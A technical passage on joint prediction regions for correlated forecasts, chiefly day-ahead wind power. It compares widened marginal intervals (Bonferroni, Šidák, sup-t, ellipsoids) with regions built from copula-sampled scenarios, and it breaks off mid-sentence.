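# Joint prediction regions for correlated forecasts: widened marginal intervals compared with sampled scenarios

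## Marginal intervals, scenarios and joint coverage

A joint prediction region is a set of values that should contain several uncertain quantities at once, with a probability that the forecaster states in advance. Much of the work on such regions concerns electricity, and the usual example is a wind farm. Each day its operator receives a forecast for each hour of the next day and an interval around it that should contain the actual output with 90% probability. The 90% applies to each hour separately, so the probability that the output stays within all 24 intervals is lower, and can be much lower.

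Some users do not need that second probability. A producer who sells tomorrow's power on a day-ahead market makes a separate offer for each hour and pays for any deviation from it. Pinson (2013), in *Wind Energy*, explains that the best offer for each hour is a single quantile of that hour's forecast if the hours do not affect one another and the producer is too small to move prices. If a shortfall costs three times as much per unit as a surplus, the best offer is the amount that output has a 25% chance of falling below.

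Separate forecasts for each hour are not enough when the outcome of one hour constrains the next. The charge in a battery at 18:00 depends on every forecast error since midnight. Power stations need time to start and can change their output only so fast, so an operator deciding a day ahead which of them to run has to consider the hours together. *Towards Improved Understanding of the Applicability of Uncertainty Forecasts in the Electric Power Industry* (Bessa, Möhrlen and colleagues, 2017) adds the example of maintenance at sea, where technicians can reach and repair a turbine only if the wind and waves stay below a safety limit for the whole job.

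### From one hour to the whole day

Write $X_1, \dots, X_D$ for the quantities that the forecaster predicts together, here the wind farm's output in each of $D = 24$ hours as a share of its capacity. The forecast error at an hour is the difference between the measured output and the forecast. It is known only afterwards. Beforehand the forecaster can describe how large it may turn out to be, most often with a marginal interval, which is a lower limit $L_h$ and an upper limit $U_h$ for one hour alone such that

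$$P(L_h \le X_h \le U_h) = p.$$

Here $p$ is the nominal coverage, 0.9 for a 90% interval. The limits are usually the 5% quantile (the level that output falls below with 5% probability) and the 95% quantile. Joint coverage is the probability that all the intervals hold at once:

$$P(L_1 \le X_1 \le U_1,\ \dots,\ L_D \le X_D \le U_D).$$

Operators often see marginal intervals as a fan chart, a set of nested shaded bands, and Bessa and colleagues warn that a reader may mistake the edge of a band for a possible course of the day. One of their charts has a 90% interval at noon that runs from about 26% to 63% of capacity, which applies only to noon. The bottom edge of such a band joins 24 separate one-in-twenty outcomes, and a day that followed it throughout would normally be far rarer than one in twenty.

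How much coverage the band loses depends on the correlation between the hourly errors. If the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, so a band of 90% intervals contains all the outcomes 81% of the time over two hours, 53% over six, 28% over twelve and only 8% over the full day ($0.9^{24} \approx 0.08$). If the errors are so strongly correlated that a day outside its interval at one hour is outside at all of them, the band contains the whole day 90% of the time. In both cases an average of 2.4 hours per day fall outside, since the average number of misses does not depend on the correlation. Correlation concentrates these misses in fewer days, so more days have none.

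Real wind forecasts lie between these extremes, because weather persists from hour to hour. If a front that raises the wind arrives two hours earlier than the weather model predicted, the forecast is too low throughout those two hours. Pinson, Papaefthymiou and colleagues (2009), in *From Probabilistic Forecasts to Statistical Scenarios of Short-term Wind Power Production*, tracked the correlations between forecast errors for a Danish wind farm and found that they fell sharply as the hours moved further apart. Early in their record, however, errors between 12 and 32 hours ahead were strongly correlated, perhaps because the weather forecasts had missed a daily cycle in the wind. About three months later this correlation had gone. A forecaster with no estimate of the dependence can still widen all the intervals by a fixed rule such as the Bonferroni or Šidák correction, which the next section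 derives.

The same correlation that raises the joint coverage of the band makes storage harder to plan, because errors of the same sign add up over the day. The variance of the day's total error is the sum of all 24 × 24 covariances between hours, but a planner who assumes independence counts only the 24 variances. Nikseresht (2026), in *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling*, measured the difference on day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand for New England and for PJM, the grid operator of the Mid-Atlantic states. Correlation multiplied the standard deviation of the daily total by 3.36 in New England and 3.85 in PJM, where the largest possible factor for 24 hours is $\sqrt{24} \approx 4.9$. A 95% band for the total that ignored correlation missed on 47.6% and 55.6% of the test days, respectively, while one that used the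 full covariance missed on 6.1% and 5.2%. The forecasts used actual temperatures as input, so their errors exclude weather-forecast errors, which would probably have added more correlation. Haessig, Multon and colleagues, in *Energy storage sizing for wind power*, found that day-ahead wind forecast errors are also significantly correlated over several hours, with a major effect on storage performance.

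### Scenarios from a Gaussian copula

A forecaster can convey the dependence between hours by issuing scenarios, each of which is one sampled outcome for all $D$ hours of the day. A set of $S$ scenarios is a table with $S$ rows and $D$ columns. Each column reproduces the marginal forecast for its hour, and the combinations of values within the rows represent the dependence.

The recipe of Pinson and colleagues starts from marginal forecasts that already exist and adds the dependence with a copula, a function that joins marginal distributions into a joint one. Theirs is the Gaussian copula, which takes its dependence from the multivariate normal distribution. If $F_h$ is the forecast distribution for hour $h$, so that $F_h(x)$ is the probability of an output below $x$, the joint distribution is

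$$F(x_1, \dots, x_D) = \Phi_\Sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(F_1(x_1)), \dots, \Phi^{-1}(F_D(x_D))\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\Phi_\Sigma$ its $D$-dimensional version with correlation matrix $\Sigma$. In practice the forecaster goes through five steps.

1. Take the past forecasts and the outputs that followed, and turn each output into the probability that its own forecast had given to anything lower, $u_h = F_h(x_h)$. If the farm produced 60% of capacity in an hour when the forecast gave an 80% chance of less than that, then $u_h = 0.8$. When the forecasts are well calibrated, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
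2. Map each probability to a normal score, $z_h = \Phi^{-1}(u_h)$. The 0.8 becomes 0.84. Wind power is skewed and cannot leave the range from zero to full capacity, but its scores follow a standard normal distribution.
3. Estimate the correlation matrix of the scores. Pinson and colleagues update it with each new vector of scores, $\Sigma_t = \lambda \Sigma_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, z z^\top$, and then rescale it so that the diagonal is 1. They set $\lambda = 0.995$, which gives the matrix a memory of about 200 hourly observations, a little over a week.
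4. Draw $S$ random vectors from the normal distribution with mean zero and this correlation matrix.
5. Map each vector back through tomorrow's marginal forecasts, $x_h = F_h^{-1}(\Phi(z_h))$. A draw of 1.28 for 15:00 corresponds to a probability of 0.90, so the scenario takes the 90% quantile of the 15:00 forecast. If 15:00 and 16:00 have a high correlation, the draw for 16:00 will probably be high too.

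Only the correlation comes from past data. The level and spread of each hour come from tomorrow's forecast, so the same correlation matrix produces quite different scenarios for a calm day and a stormy day.

Pinson and colleagues tested their method on a 21 MW wind farm in northern Denmark, using hourly forecasts up to 43 hours ahead from March 2001 to April 2003. The normal scores were close to normally distributed at each lead time, with a mean near zero, a standard deviation of 0.95 and a slight skew. They then generated 10,000 scenarios per forecast and counted how many fell between neighbouring quantiles of the marginal forecasts. Each gap should contain 5% of the scenarios, and the share was close to that throughout. This is evidence that the procedure reproduces the marginal forecasts it was given, but it is a weak test of the scenarios because it checks one hour at a time. Scenarios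 drawn with no correlation between hours would pass equally well. Pinson and colleagues also assume that the scores are jointly normal, as the simplest option, which does not follow from the scores being normal at each hour.

It also depends on the marginals being calibrated. If they are not, the values in step 1 are not evenly spread, the scores are not normal, and the errors of the marginals carry over into the scenarios. The matrix also reflects the last week or so, not tomorrow's weather. Pinson and colleagues expected errors to be more interdependent in weather prone to mistimed fronts, but they left a forecast-dependent matrix to later work.

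Scenarios can also come from weather models. Weather centres run their models many times with slightly different starting conditions or equations, and a forecaster can convert each run into wind power. Bessa and colleagues compare these scenarios with statistical ones. Statistical scenarios take little computation, so a forecaster can produce thousands, but they need a long record of past errors and contain few extremes if the record contained few. Weather-model runs develop over time in a physically coherent way, but they often have too little spread for wind power unless the forecaster recalibrates them.

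### What scenarios contain and what regions contain

A user can estimate the probability of almost any event by counting the scenarios in which it occurs. The share of scenarios in which output drops by half of capacity within three hours estimates the probability of such a ramp, and the total energy in each scenario gives a distribution for the day's energy. A joint region has a single probability and does not show which outcomes inside it are more likely. If the region is a joint box, made of one interval per hour, it contains paths that no weather could produce, such as one that alternates between the bottom and top of the band every hour.

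A region contains a continuum of outcomes, whereas a scenario set contains only $S$. Tomorrow's actual path will almost certainly not be among the 500 sampled paths, so a schedule that works for all 500 may still fail. A scheduler who wants protection against every outcome within some limits needs the limits themselves. *Polyhedral Predictive Regions For Power System Applications* (Golestaneh, Pinson and Gooi, 2018) explains how this difference affects the choice of optimisation method. Stochastic programming uses scenarios to find the plan with the best average result, which requires heavy computation. Robust optimisation uses a region, because it looks for a plan that remains feasible at every point in a set. Chance-constrained optimisation, in which a plan may break its limits with no more than a stated probability, also uses a region. A region is also smaller, since a box for 24 hours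 consists of 48 numbers and 500 scenarios consist of 12,000.

A forecaster can derive a region from scenarios but cannot recover the scenarios from the region. *From Marginal to Simultaneous Prediction Intervals of Wind Power* (Bessa, 2015) proposed joint intervals as another way to communicate a whole trajectory. A section below covers the method of adjusted intervals, which widens the marginal band until it encloses enough scenarios.

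### Measuring coverage and size

Whether a region has the coverage that the forecaster stated is a question for past cases. Let $\xi_t$ be 1 if the whole observed path of day $t$ lies inside that day's region and 0 if it leaves the region at even one hour. Over $T$ days the empirical coverage is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t,$$

and calibration is the agreement between $\hat p$ and the nominal $p$. A perfectly calibrated region will still miss its nominal coverage by some amount in any finite test. Each day is a hit or a miss with variance $p(1-p)$, so the average over $T$ independent days has the standard error

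$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}}.$$

The standard error of the empirical coverage of a 90% region is 3 percentage points with 100 test days and 1 point with 900. Golestaneh, Pinson and Gooi evaluated their wind regions on the 245 days from May to December 2013, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points. An empirical coverage of 87% in such a test would not be significant evidence against a nominal 90%.

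The 24 hours of a day count as one case here, because the question is whether the region contained the whole day. Cases are also not always independent, and Pinson notes that correlation between forecast errors reduces the effective size of a test sample. The Danish wind farm's record has 16,900 forecast series, but a new one started every hour and ran for up to 43 hours, so each hour appears in dozens of them. Only about 390 stretches of that length fit into the record without overlap. For a 90% region, the formula gives a standard error of 0.2 percentage points with 16,900 cases and 1.5 with 390, and the second figure is much more accurate.

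Coverage by itself is easy to obtain. An interval from zero to full capacity at every hour always holds and tells the operator nothing. What the forecaster wants, in the words of Golestaneh, Pinson and colleagues (2017), in *Ellipsoidal Prediction Regions for Multivariate Uncertainty Characterization*, is calibrated regions "with a minimal area or volume possible". The term for smallness at a given coverage is sharpness. For a joint box the volume is the product of the widths,

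$$V = \prod_{h=1}^{D} (U_h - L_h).$$

Golestaneh and colleagues estimate the volume of regions of other shapes by scattering random points over the feasible range, zero to full capacity at every hour, and taking the share that lands inside. This is impractical when the volume is tiny, as it usually is in 24 dimensions. A box with a width of 0.4 of capacity at every hour has a volume of about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, so one random point in several billion would land in it.

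Raw volumes are also hard to compare. If the widths of a 24-hour band are 0.5 instead of 0.4, the band is a quarter wider, but its volume is 212 times as large. The root volume, $V^{1/D}$, removes this exaggeration. For a box it is the geometric mean of the widths, here 0.5 against 0.4, and can be read as an average width per hour. However, one very narrow interval can lower it considerably. A box with 23 widths of 0.5 and one of 0.001 has a root volume of 0.39. This is a good reason to leave out the night hours when computing the root volume for a solar forecast.

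In their paper on ellipsoids, Golestaneh and colleagues combine coverage and size into one score, the absolute value of the average of $(\xi_t - p)\,V_t^{1/D}$, where lower is better. If all the regions have the same volume, the score is the root volume times the absolute gap between empirical and nominal coverage. Regions that match their nominal coverage exactly then score zero whatever their size, so the score cannot distinguish small calibrated regions from large ones. That comparison requires coverage and root volume to be reported separately.

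## Theory: what marginal intervals alone can guarantee

Suppose a forecaster has $D$ marginal intervals, each with coverage $m$, and knows nothing about how the errors depend on one another. The joint coverage cannot exceed $m$, because a day that stays inside all the intervals also stays inside any one of them. The lower limit comes from counting misses. Each interval misses on a share $1-m$ of days, so the share of days with at least one miss is at most $D(1-m)$, and smaller if some days have several. Together,

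$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - D(1-m)\big) \;\le\; P(\text{all } D \text{ intervals hold}) \;\le\; m.$$

Two calibrated 90% intervals hold jointly with a probability between 80% and 90%, and six with a probability between 40% and 90%. With ten or more, the lower limit is zero, so 24 such intervals covering a day do not alone guarantee any positive probability that all 24 hold.

Both limits are attainable. Joint coverage equals $m$ if all the hours miss on the same days. For the lower limit, suppose 24 arcs, each a tenth of the circumference long, are laid end to end around a circle. They go round 2.4 times, so every point lies under two or three arcs. If a random point is picked each day and hour $h$ misses when arc $h$ covers that point, every hour misses on 10% of days, which is the nominal rate, but no day is free of misses. Weather does not behave like this, but the marginal intervals alone do not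 rule it out. Lux and Papapantoleon (2016), in *Improved Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds on d-copulas and applications in model-free finance*, give the same limits for one-sided intervals, where they are known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and cite Rüschendorf's proof that the lower bound is the best possible for any number of quantities.

### The Bonferroni correction

To guarantee a joint coverage $p$ whatever the dependence, the forecaster sets the lower limit equal to $p$ and solves for the marginal level:

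$$1 - D(1-m) = p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = 1 - \frac{1-p}{D}.$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 10% miss probability equally among the 24 hours. Each hour gets 0.42%, so its interval runs from the 0.21% quantile to the 99.79% quantile. For normal errors, the half-width is 2.87 standard deviations, compared with 1.64 for a marginal 90% interval.

The shares can be unequal, as long as they add up to $1-p$. A solar forecaster can give the night hours no share, because output is certain to be zero then. Splitting the total equally among 12 daylight hours reduces the half-width to 2.64.

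### The Šidák correction

For independent errors, whose joint coverage is $m^D$, the required level is $m = p^{1/D}$. For 24 hours and $p = 0.9$ this is 99.56%, or a half-width of 2.85. The Šidák correction uses this level for correlated errors too. Šidák (1967), in *Rectangular Confidence Regions for the Means of Multivariate Normal Distributions*, supplied the justification, an inequality for jointly normal errors $Z_1, \dots, Z_D$ with mean zero and any correlation matrix:

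$$P(|Z_1| \le a_1, \dots, |Z_D| \le a_D) \;\ge\; \prod_{h=1}^{D} P(|Z_h| \le a_h).$$

If the forecast errors are jointly normal and each marginal interval is centred on the mean, correlation of either sign can only raise the joint coverage of the box formed by these intervals above its value under independence.

The second condition matters to a user who needs only one side of the band, such as an operator who holds reserves against a shortfall. If the errors at two hours have a correlation of −1 and each has a one-sided limit that holds 70% of the time, both limits hold only 40% of the time, compared with 49% under independence. The errors are equal and opposite, so the two limits never fail together. If no correlation is negative, the product rule is safe for one-sided limits too. For the general case, Jin, Ke and Wang (2026), in *Applications of Royen's Gaussian Correlation Inequality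 in high-dimensional testing*, conjecture that the worst correlation matrix has a correlation of $-1/(D-1)$ between every pair, and prove this for up to four quantities.

The first condition requires only the dependence to be normal. If the forecaster uses a Gaussian copula and takes each interval between matching quantiles, such as 0.2% and 99.8%, mapping the outputs to normal scores turns every interval into one centred on zero. The inequality therefore applies however skewed the wind power distribution is.

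Royen (2014), in *A simple proof of the Gaussian correlation conjecture*, extended the product rule from intervals to any two convex regions symmetric about the mean. If the errors are jointly normal and both regions are centred, a forecaster who issues a 95% joint box for the 24 hours and a 95% interval for the day's total energy can therefore say that both hold with probability at least 90.25%.

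Without normal dependence, the Šidák correction does not guarantee its nominal joint coverage, but the possible shortfall is small when the target is high. For a 90% target, the correction sets each marginal interval at 99.56%, and the lower limit on joint coverage is then 89.5%, only half a percentage point below the target. At $p = 0.5$ the same calculation gives 32%, so the choice between the two corrections matters.

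### What correlation would save

Perfectly correlated errors need no widening, so Bonferroni would make the band 74% too wide. Between perfect correlation and independence, a forecaster who knows the correlation matrix can compute the exact half-width, which is the number $c$ such that the largest absolute standardised error stays below $c$ with probability $p$. Econometricians call the resulting box a sup-t band and use it for sets of estimated parameters, whose errors are also approximately normal. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller (2017) point out in *Simultaneous Confidence Bands* that it is the narrowest box with full joint coverage among those that widen every interval by the same factor. Their *Supplementary Appendix For “Simultaneous Confidence Bands”* (2018) shows that its half-width always lies between the marginal value and the Šidák value, here 1.64 and 2.85.

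How much width a forecaster would save in practice depends on where the errors fall in that range, and the saving is large only when the correlation is strong. In *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026), marginal 95% bands contained the whole response curve only 63% to 68% of the time, and the exact half-widths for 95% joint coverage were 2.74 to 2.77 standard errors. The curve ran to horizon 8, which makes nine points if it starts at horizon zero. With nine independent errors, the marginal bands would contain the whole curve 63% of the time and the joint half-width would be 2.77, so ignoring the correlation would have widened the joint bands by at most about 1%.

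*Simultaneous Inference Bands for Autocorrelations* (Hassler, Pohle and Zahn, 2025) gives an example with strongly correlated estimates. When each value of a time series depends on the previous one with a coefficient of 0.75, neighbouring estimated autocorrelations have a correlation of about 0.96. A 90% Bonferroni band is then about 15% wider than the exact band and contains all the true autocorrelations about 95% of the time. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller found a larger difference when they estimated how output responds to a change in monetary policy, with an exact band about 35% narrower than the Bonferroni band.

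The Šidák half-width grows slowly with the number of forecast periods $D$, roughly as the square root of $\log D$. Moving from 24 hours to 96 quarter-hours raises it from 2.85 to 3.26, even if all 96 errors are independent.

### Low coverage still needs a wide box

A 5% interval for a single normal error has a half-width of only 0.06 standard deviations. For 24 independent errors to all fall inside a box with 5% probability, each marginal interval needs $0.05^{1/24} \approx 88\%$ coverage, which makes it nearly as wide as the usual 90% interval. A 95% box needs marginal intervals with 99.8% coverage.

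| Joint coverage | Marginal level under independence | Half-width, perfect correlation | Half-width, Šidák | Half-width, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.3% | 0.06 | 1.57 | 2.06 |
| 50% | 97.2% | 0.67 | 2.19 | 2.31 |
| 90% | 99.56% | 1.64 | 2.85 | 2.87 |
| 95% | 99.79% | 1.96 | 3.07 | 3.08 |

*Half-widths in standard deviations for 24 normal errors. The Šidák value is exact if the errors are independent.*

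The point forecast is the single most likely outcome, but almost no days fall near the centre of a high-dimensional distribution. At any one hour, the error is smaller than half a standard deviation 38% of the time, but the chance that all 24 independent errors are that small is about one in ten billion. A box must therefore be wide to contain even 5% of days, and doubling its width is enough to contain 95%.

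Correlation matters most at low joint coverage, in the upper rows of the table. The half-widths under perfect correlation and independence can differ by a factor of 1.6 at 95% coverage and by a factor of 25 at 5%. Bonferroni also deteriorates at low coverage. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller put it within 4% of Šidák at the usual levels, but they looked only at coverages of 68% and above. At 5% it is 31% wider than Šidák, because nearly every day has misses, most have several, and Bonferroni's sum counts each one separately.

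### What a box pays for its shape

The exact half-width is the best that a box with equal standardised widths can do, but the sides of any box are parallel to the axes, so the limits for one hour cannot depend on the value at another. For example, if the errors at two neighbouring hours have unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.45. The marginal 90% box nevertheless includes the corner with an error of +1.64 at the first hour and −1.64 at the second, where the difference is more than seven standard deviations from zero.

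An ellipsoid can leave such corners out. For normal errors $e$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the ellipsoid with coverage $p$ contains every point for which

$$e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e \le \chi^2_{D,p},$$

where $\chi^2_{D,p}$ is the $p$ quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $D$ degrees of freedom. Its surface joins points of equal probability density, so no region of the same coverage has a smaller volume. That volume is

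$$V = \frac{\pi^{D/2}}{\Gamma(D/2+1)}\,\big(\chi^2_{D,p}\big)^{D/2}\sqrt{\det\Sigma}.$$

For 12 hours with unit variances and a correlation of $0.9^{|i-j|}$ between hours $i$ and $j$, $\chi^2_{12,0.9} = 18.5$ and $\sqrt{\det\Sigma} = 0.19^{5.5}$, or about 0.00011, so the 90% ellipsoid has a volume of about 5,900. Each of the box's 12 intervals must cover at least 90% on its own, so each is at least 3.29 wide, and the box's volume is at least $3.29^{12}$, about 1.6 million. The box is therefore at least 270 times as large as the ellipsoid, or about 1.6 times per dimension.

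The factor of 270 is a lower bound that no box with 90% joint coverage reaches, because 12 marginal 90% intervals together cover the outcome less than 90% of the time when the correlation is 0.9. The Šidák half-width for 12 hours is 2.62 standard deviations. Bonferroni's sum can be tightened by subtracting, for each pair of neighbouring hours, the probability that both outcomes fall outside their intervals. This requires only the correlation between neighbours and reduces the half-width to about 2.40. The smallest box of equal widths therefore has a root volume between 3.3 and 4.8, compared with 2.1 for the ellipsoid.

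Most of that gap comes from the correlation. With 12 independent errors, the ellipsoid is a ball with a root volume of 4.41 and the box has a root volume of 5.24, so the box is only 1.2 times as wide per dimension. As the correlation rises, the ellipsoid narrows in every direction in which neighbouring hours differ and its volume falls towards zero, but the box cannot become narrower than its marginal intervals.

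Some users, however, need a bound on the total error rather than a small volume. The ellipsoid extends far in the direction where all the errors have the same sign, so in the 12-hour example the largest total error inside it is 43, compared with 31 inside the Šidák box. A planner who has to cover the worst total in the region, for example to size a battery, would be better off with the box, even though its volume is tens of thousands of times as large. Drawing a box around the ellipsoid gives 24 readable intervals, but their half-width is $\sqrt{\chi^2_{24,0.9}} = 5.8$, twice the Šidák value. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) notes that a reader can see a box on a chart in any number of dimensions but an ellipsoid only in two, which also favours building a box directly.

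### What the results assume

Bonferroni makes the weakest assumptions, but it still needs marginal intervals that are calibrated at the level it requires. A correct 99.58% interval for a given hour misses about once in 245 days, the length of Golestaneh and colleagues' test, so the forecaster has almost no way to check it. If each interval misses on 1% of days instead of 0.42%, the joint guarantee falls from 90% to 76%. Calibration is harder for wind power because the forecaster cannot take the 0.2% quantile from a normal distribution and has to estimate it from a record that may contain only a few days that extreme.

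The normal-error results also treat the parameters as known. Fonseca, Giummolè and Vidoni, in *A note on simultaneous calibrated prediction intervals for time series*, show that joint limits computed from estimated parameters miss their nominal coverage by a term of order $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of past observations. This error is negligible for an hourly record of several years but substantial for the 20 observations in their simulations. They reduce it by simulating many histories from the fitted model, refitting the model to each, and adjusting the half-width for the coverage the refitted limits achieve. Their limits did worse when each value depended strongly on the one before, which is also when the exact box saves the most width.

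The ellipsoid depends on the correlation matrix far more than any box does. If the forecaster in the 12-hour example assumes a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring hours when the true value is 0.8, the average of $e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e$ rises from 12 to 22. This is past the 90% limit of 18.5, and the ellipsoid contains fewer than half of all days. The Bonferroni and Šidák boxes use no correlation matrix, so this mistake does not affect their guarantees.

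## How marginal intervals are widened by counting scenarios

Calculating the exact half-width of a box requires normal errors and a known correlation matrix, and the Bonferroni and Šidák corrections ignore the correlation. A forecaster with a set of scenarios can instead widen the marginal intervals a little at a time, count how many scenarios stay inside the band for the whole day, and stop when the share reaches the target. This method accounts for the dependence between hours because the scenarios already contain it.

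Kolsrud introduced this method, called adjusted intervals, for economic series in *Time-simultaneous prediction band for a time series* (2007). The same paper introduced Chebyshev bands, which rank the scenarios by their distance from the average scenario. Li and Chan credit Kolsrud with both methods in *Simultaneous Prediction Intervals* and apply them to forecasts of death rates. Bessa applied them to wind power in 2015.

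### The algorithm

The forecaster starts with $S$ scenarios and one marginal interval per hour, each with coverage $p$, the target for the whole box. *Multivariate Prediction Intervals for Photovoltaic Power Generation* (Golestaneh and Gooi, 2018) gives the procedure for solar power in four steps.

1. Set the box equal to the marginal intervals.
2. At every hour, lower the bottom limit to the next scenario value below it and raise the top limit to the next scenario value above it.
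3. Count the scenarios that lie inside the box at all $D$ hours.
4. If their share is below $p$, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The scenarios and the marginal intervals usually describe the same forecast. Li and Chan simulate the scenarios first, then find each year's marginal interval by cutting equal numbers of values from the top and bottom of the sample. Bessa starts with the marginal intervals and generates scenarios from them with a Gaussian copula. Either way, the scenarios add only the dependence between forecast values, which determines how many steps the widening takes.

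The finished box is therefore a marginal band at some level $m$ above the joint target. Bonferroni and Šidák set $m$ by formula, whereas a forecaster who uses adjusted intervals estimates it by counting the scenarios that stay inside the box. If the errors are correlated, counting gives a lower $m$ than either formula.

Adjusted intervals rely on scenarios as much as convex hulls and other regions that forecasters build directly from scenarios do. They differ in that they always form a box, and the forecaster sets its size by widening a given band until it holds enough scenarios.

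### Twelve scenarios by hand

Suppose a forecaster has twelve scenarios of wind power, as a percentage of capacity, for three afternoon hours and wants a box with 50% joint coverage. The scenarios have a long upper tail at 15:00.

| Scenario | 13:00 | 14:00 | 15:00 | Enters the box | Largest standardised deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 27 | 25 | never | 1.68 |
| B | 34 | 34 | 22 | never | 1.24 |
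| C | 36 | 31 | 30 | second step | 1.23 |
| D | 38 | 41 | 32 | at the start | 0.59 |
| E | 39 | 37 | 42 | at the start | 0.60 |
| F | 41 | 43 | 27 | first step | 0.90 |
| G | 42 | 39 | 38 | at the start | 0.39 |
| H | 44 | 51 | 35 | first step | 0.86 |
| I | 45 | 46 | 60 | second step | 1.35 |
| J | 47 | 55 | 46 | second step | 1.28 |
| K | 50 | 48 | 73 | never | 2.24 |
| L | 54 | 61 | 52 | never | 1.91 |

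*The last column belongs to the max-statistic method, described below.*

The marginal 50% intervals each contain six of the twelve values, but only D, E and G stay inside all three.

| | 13:00 | 14:00 | 15:00 | Scenarios inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal 50% intervals | 37–46 | 36–49 | 29–49 | 3 |
| After the first step | 36–47 | 34–51 | 27–52 | 5 |
| After the second step | 34–50 | 31–55 | 25–60 | 8 |

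After the first step the box holds five scenarios, one short of the target. The second step brings in three more, so the forecaster stops with 67% of the scenarios inside instead of 50%. The box overshoots because each step moves all six limits at once. In a 24-hour box, a step moves 48 limits and can bring in as many as 48 scenarios, a large jump if there are only 500.

Li and Chan's example has many more scenarios and a longer horizon. They forecast the death rates of Americans and Canadians aged 60 in 2004 for more than 30 years ahead. A band of 95% marginal intervals contained only 68% to 69% of the simulated paths. It would have contained at most 20% with independent errors, so the errors in their model are strongly correlated and the intervals need less widening than they would if the errors were independent. The gap between nominal and joint coverage is larger at lower nominal levels.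 In *Time-Simultaneous Fan Charts*, Chan, Li and Ng cite a result of Kolsrud's in which marginal 60% intervals contained only 30.5% of the paths.

### One multiplier for every hour

The max-statistic box replaces the stepwise widening with a single calculation. Let $x_{s,h}$ be the value of scenario $s$ at hour $h$, and let $\bar x_h$ and $\sigma_h$ be the mean and standard deviation of the scenarios at that hour. The forecaster computes for each scenario its largest standardised deviation over the day,

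$$M_s = \max_{h} \frac{|x_{s,h} - \bar x_h|}{\sigma_h},$$

takes the $p$-quantile $c$ of the $S$ values, and issues the box

$$\bar x_h - c\,\sigma_h \;\le\; X_h \;\le\; \bar x_h + c\,\sigma_h \quad \text{for all } h.$$

A scenario lies inside this box exactly when $M_s \le c$, so the box holds a share $p$ of the scenarios by construction. The box is the sup-t band of the previous section, except that its multiplier comes from the scenarios instead of a correlation matrix, so the errors need not be normal.

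In the example, the sixth smallest deviation is 1.23, from scenario C. The box runs from 33.9 to 49.6 at 13:00, from 31.0 to 54.5 at 14:00 and from 22.2 to 58.2 at 15:00. It contains six scenarios, C to H.

Kolsrud's Chebyshev band starts from the same ranking. It uses each scenario's Chebyshev distance from the mean, which is the largest difference at any one hour, measured in standard deviations. The band is the envelope of the share $p$ of scenarios with the smallest distances, meaning the tightest band that contains them. The envelope of C to H runs from 36 to 44 at 13:00, from 31 to 51 at 14:00 and from 27 to 42 at 15:00. At 15:00 it is less than half as wide as the max-statistic box, although both contain the same six scenarios. With thousands of scenarios, the envelope nearly fills the box.

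The Chebyshev band extends easily to several variables. Kolsrud (2015), in *A Time-Simultaneous Prediction Box for a Multivariate Time Series*, ranks whole sets of paths by distance. In the definition that Akram, Binning and Maih (2016) take from that paper in *Joint Prediction Bands for Macroeconomic Risk Management*, the distance is the largest standardised deviation over all variables and periods. Kolsrud's example is a 90% box for the numbers of women and men in Norway from 2000 to 2050, built from 1,000 simulated pairs of paths. The scenarios within a given Chebyshev distance fill a box, so a box drawn around them contains few others, and its coverage stays close to the share that the forecaster selected. If the selected scenarios fill a ball or an ellipsoid instead, the corners of the box drawn around them contain many unselected scenarios, which raises its coverage further above that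 share.

Akram and colleagues, economists at Norway's central bank, applied the method to US growth, inflation and interest rates over 20 quarters, using 200,000 simulated paths. The joint bands were substantially wider than the marginal ones, as expected for bands that cover 60 numbers at once. The interest-rate forecast had two peaks, one near zero and one around the rate that the central bank would set in normal conditions. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it produces a box, which cannot leave out the unlikely values between two peaks.

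### How the methods spread the extra width

Adjusted intervals cut the same number of scenarios from the top and bottom of every hour, so each hour has about the same marginal coverage and the limits follow any skew in the forecast. The max-statistic box extends the same number of standard deviations in both directions at every hour, so its marginal coverage can differ between hours, and between the upper and lower sides of the same hour, if the distributions have different shapes.

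In the example, the max-statistic box needs a multiplier of 1.28 to contain eight scenarios, as the adjusted intervals do. Its 15:00 interval then runs from 21.4 to 58.9, while the adjusted interval runs from 25 to 60. The max-statistic interval includes B, the lowest scenario at that hour, but excludes I, the second highest. For normal errors and a very large number of scenarios, the two methods give the same box.

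For wind power, a symmetric interval can also extend below zero or above full capacity, and the forecaster can cut it off at those limits without reducing coverage. For solar power at night, the standard deviation is zero, so the standardised deviation is undefined. The forecaster can leave those hours out or set a small minimum for the spread, as *FARCH* (Chaouch, 2026) does for electricity demand. A few extreme scenarios can also distort the mean and standard deviation, and *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) suggests the median and the median absolute deviation as alternatives.

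Adjusted intervals and Chebyshev bands may be similar in width. Li and Chan found that the two widths differed by less than 5% on average for death rates within one cohort. Those rates are fairly smooth, however, and the result may not hold for wind forecasts close to zero or full capacity, which are more skewed.

### New days fall outside more often than the scenarios

All these methods count coverage on the same scenarios that they use to set the limits. Only one of 500 values exceeds a limit set at the second-highest, but a new value from the same distribution has more than a 1 in 500 chance of exceeding it. Kolsrud (2007) warns that a band's expected coverage is likely to be below the nominal level. A forecaster can estimate the expected coverage with a bootstrap, which resamples the scenarios with replacement to imitate drawing new sets. Kolsrud's remedy is to require the band to contain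 a higher share of the scenarios.

The shortfall is easy to calculate for 24 independent hours, 500 scenarios and a 90% target. Adjusted intervals stop when each interval runs from the second-lowest to the second-highest scenario value. Only 48 values then lie outside, so at least 452 scenarios are inside, and on average 91% are. One step earlier the box would have held only about 82%. A new day's value at any hour is equally likely to take any of the 501 positions among the 500 sampled values, and 497 of these are inside the interval. Over 24 independent hours the new day stays inside with probability

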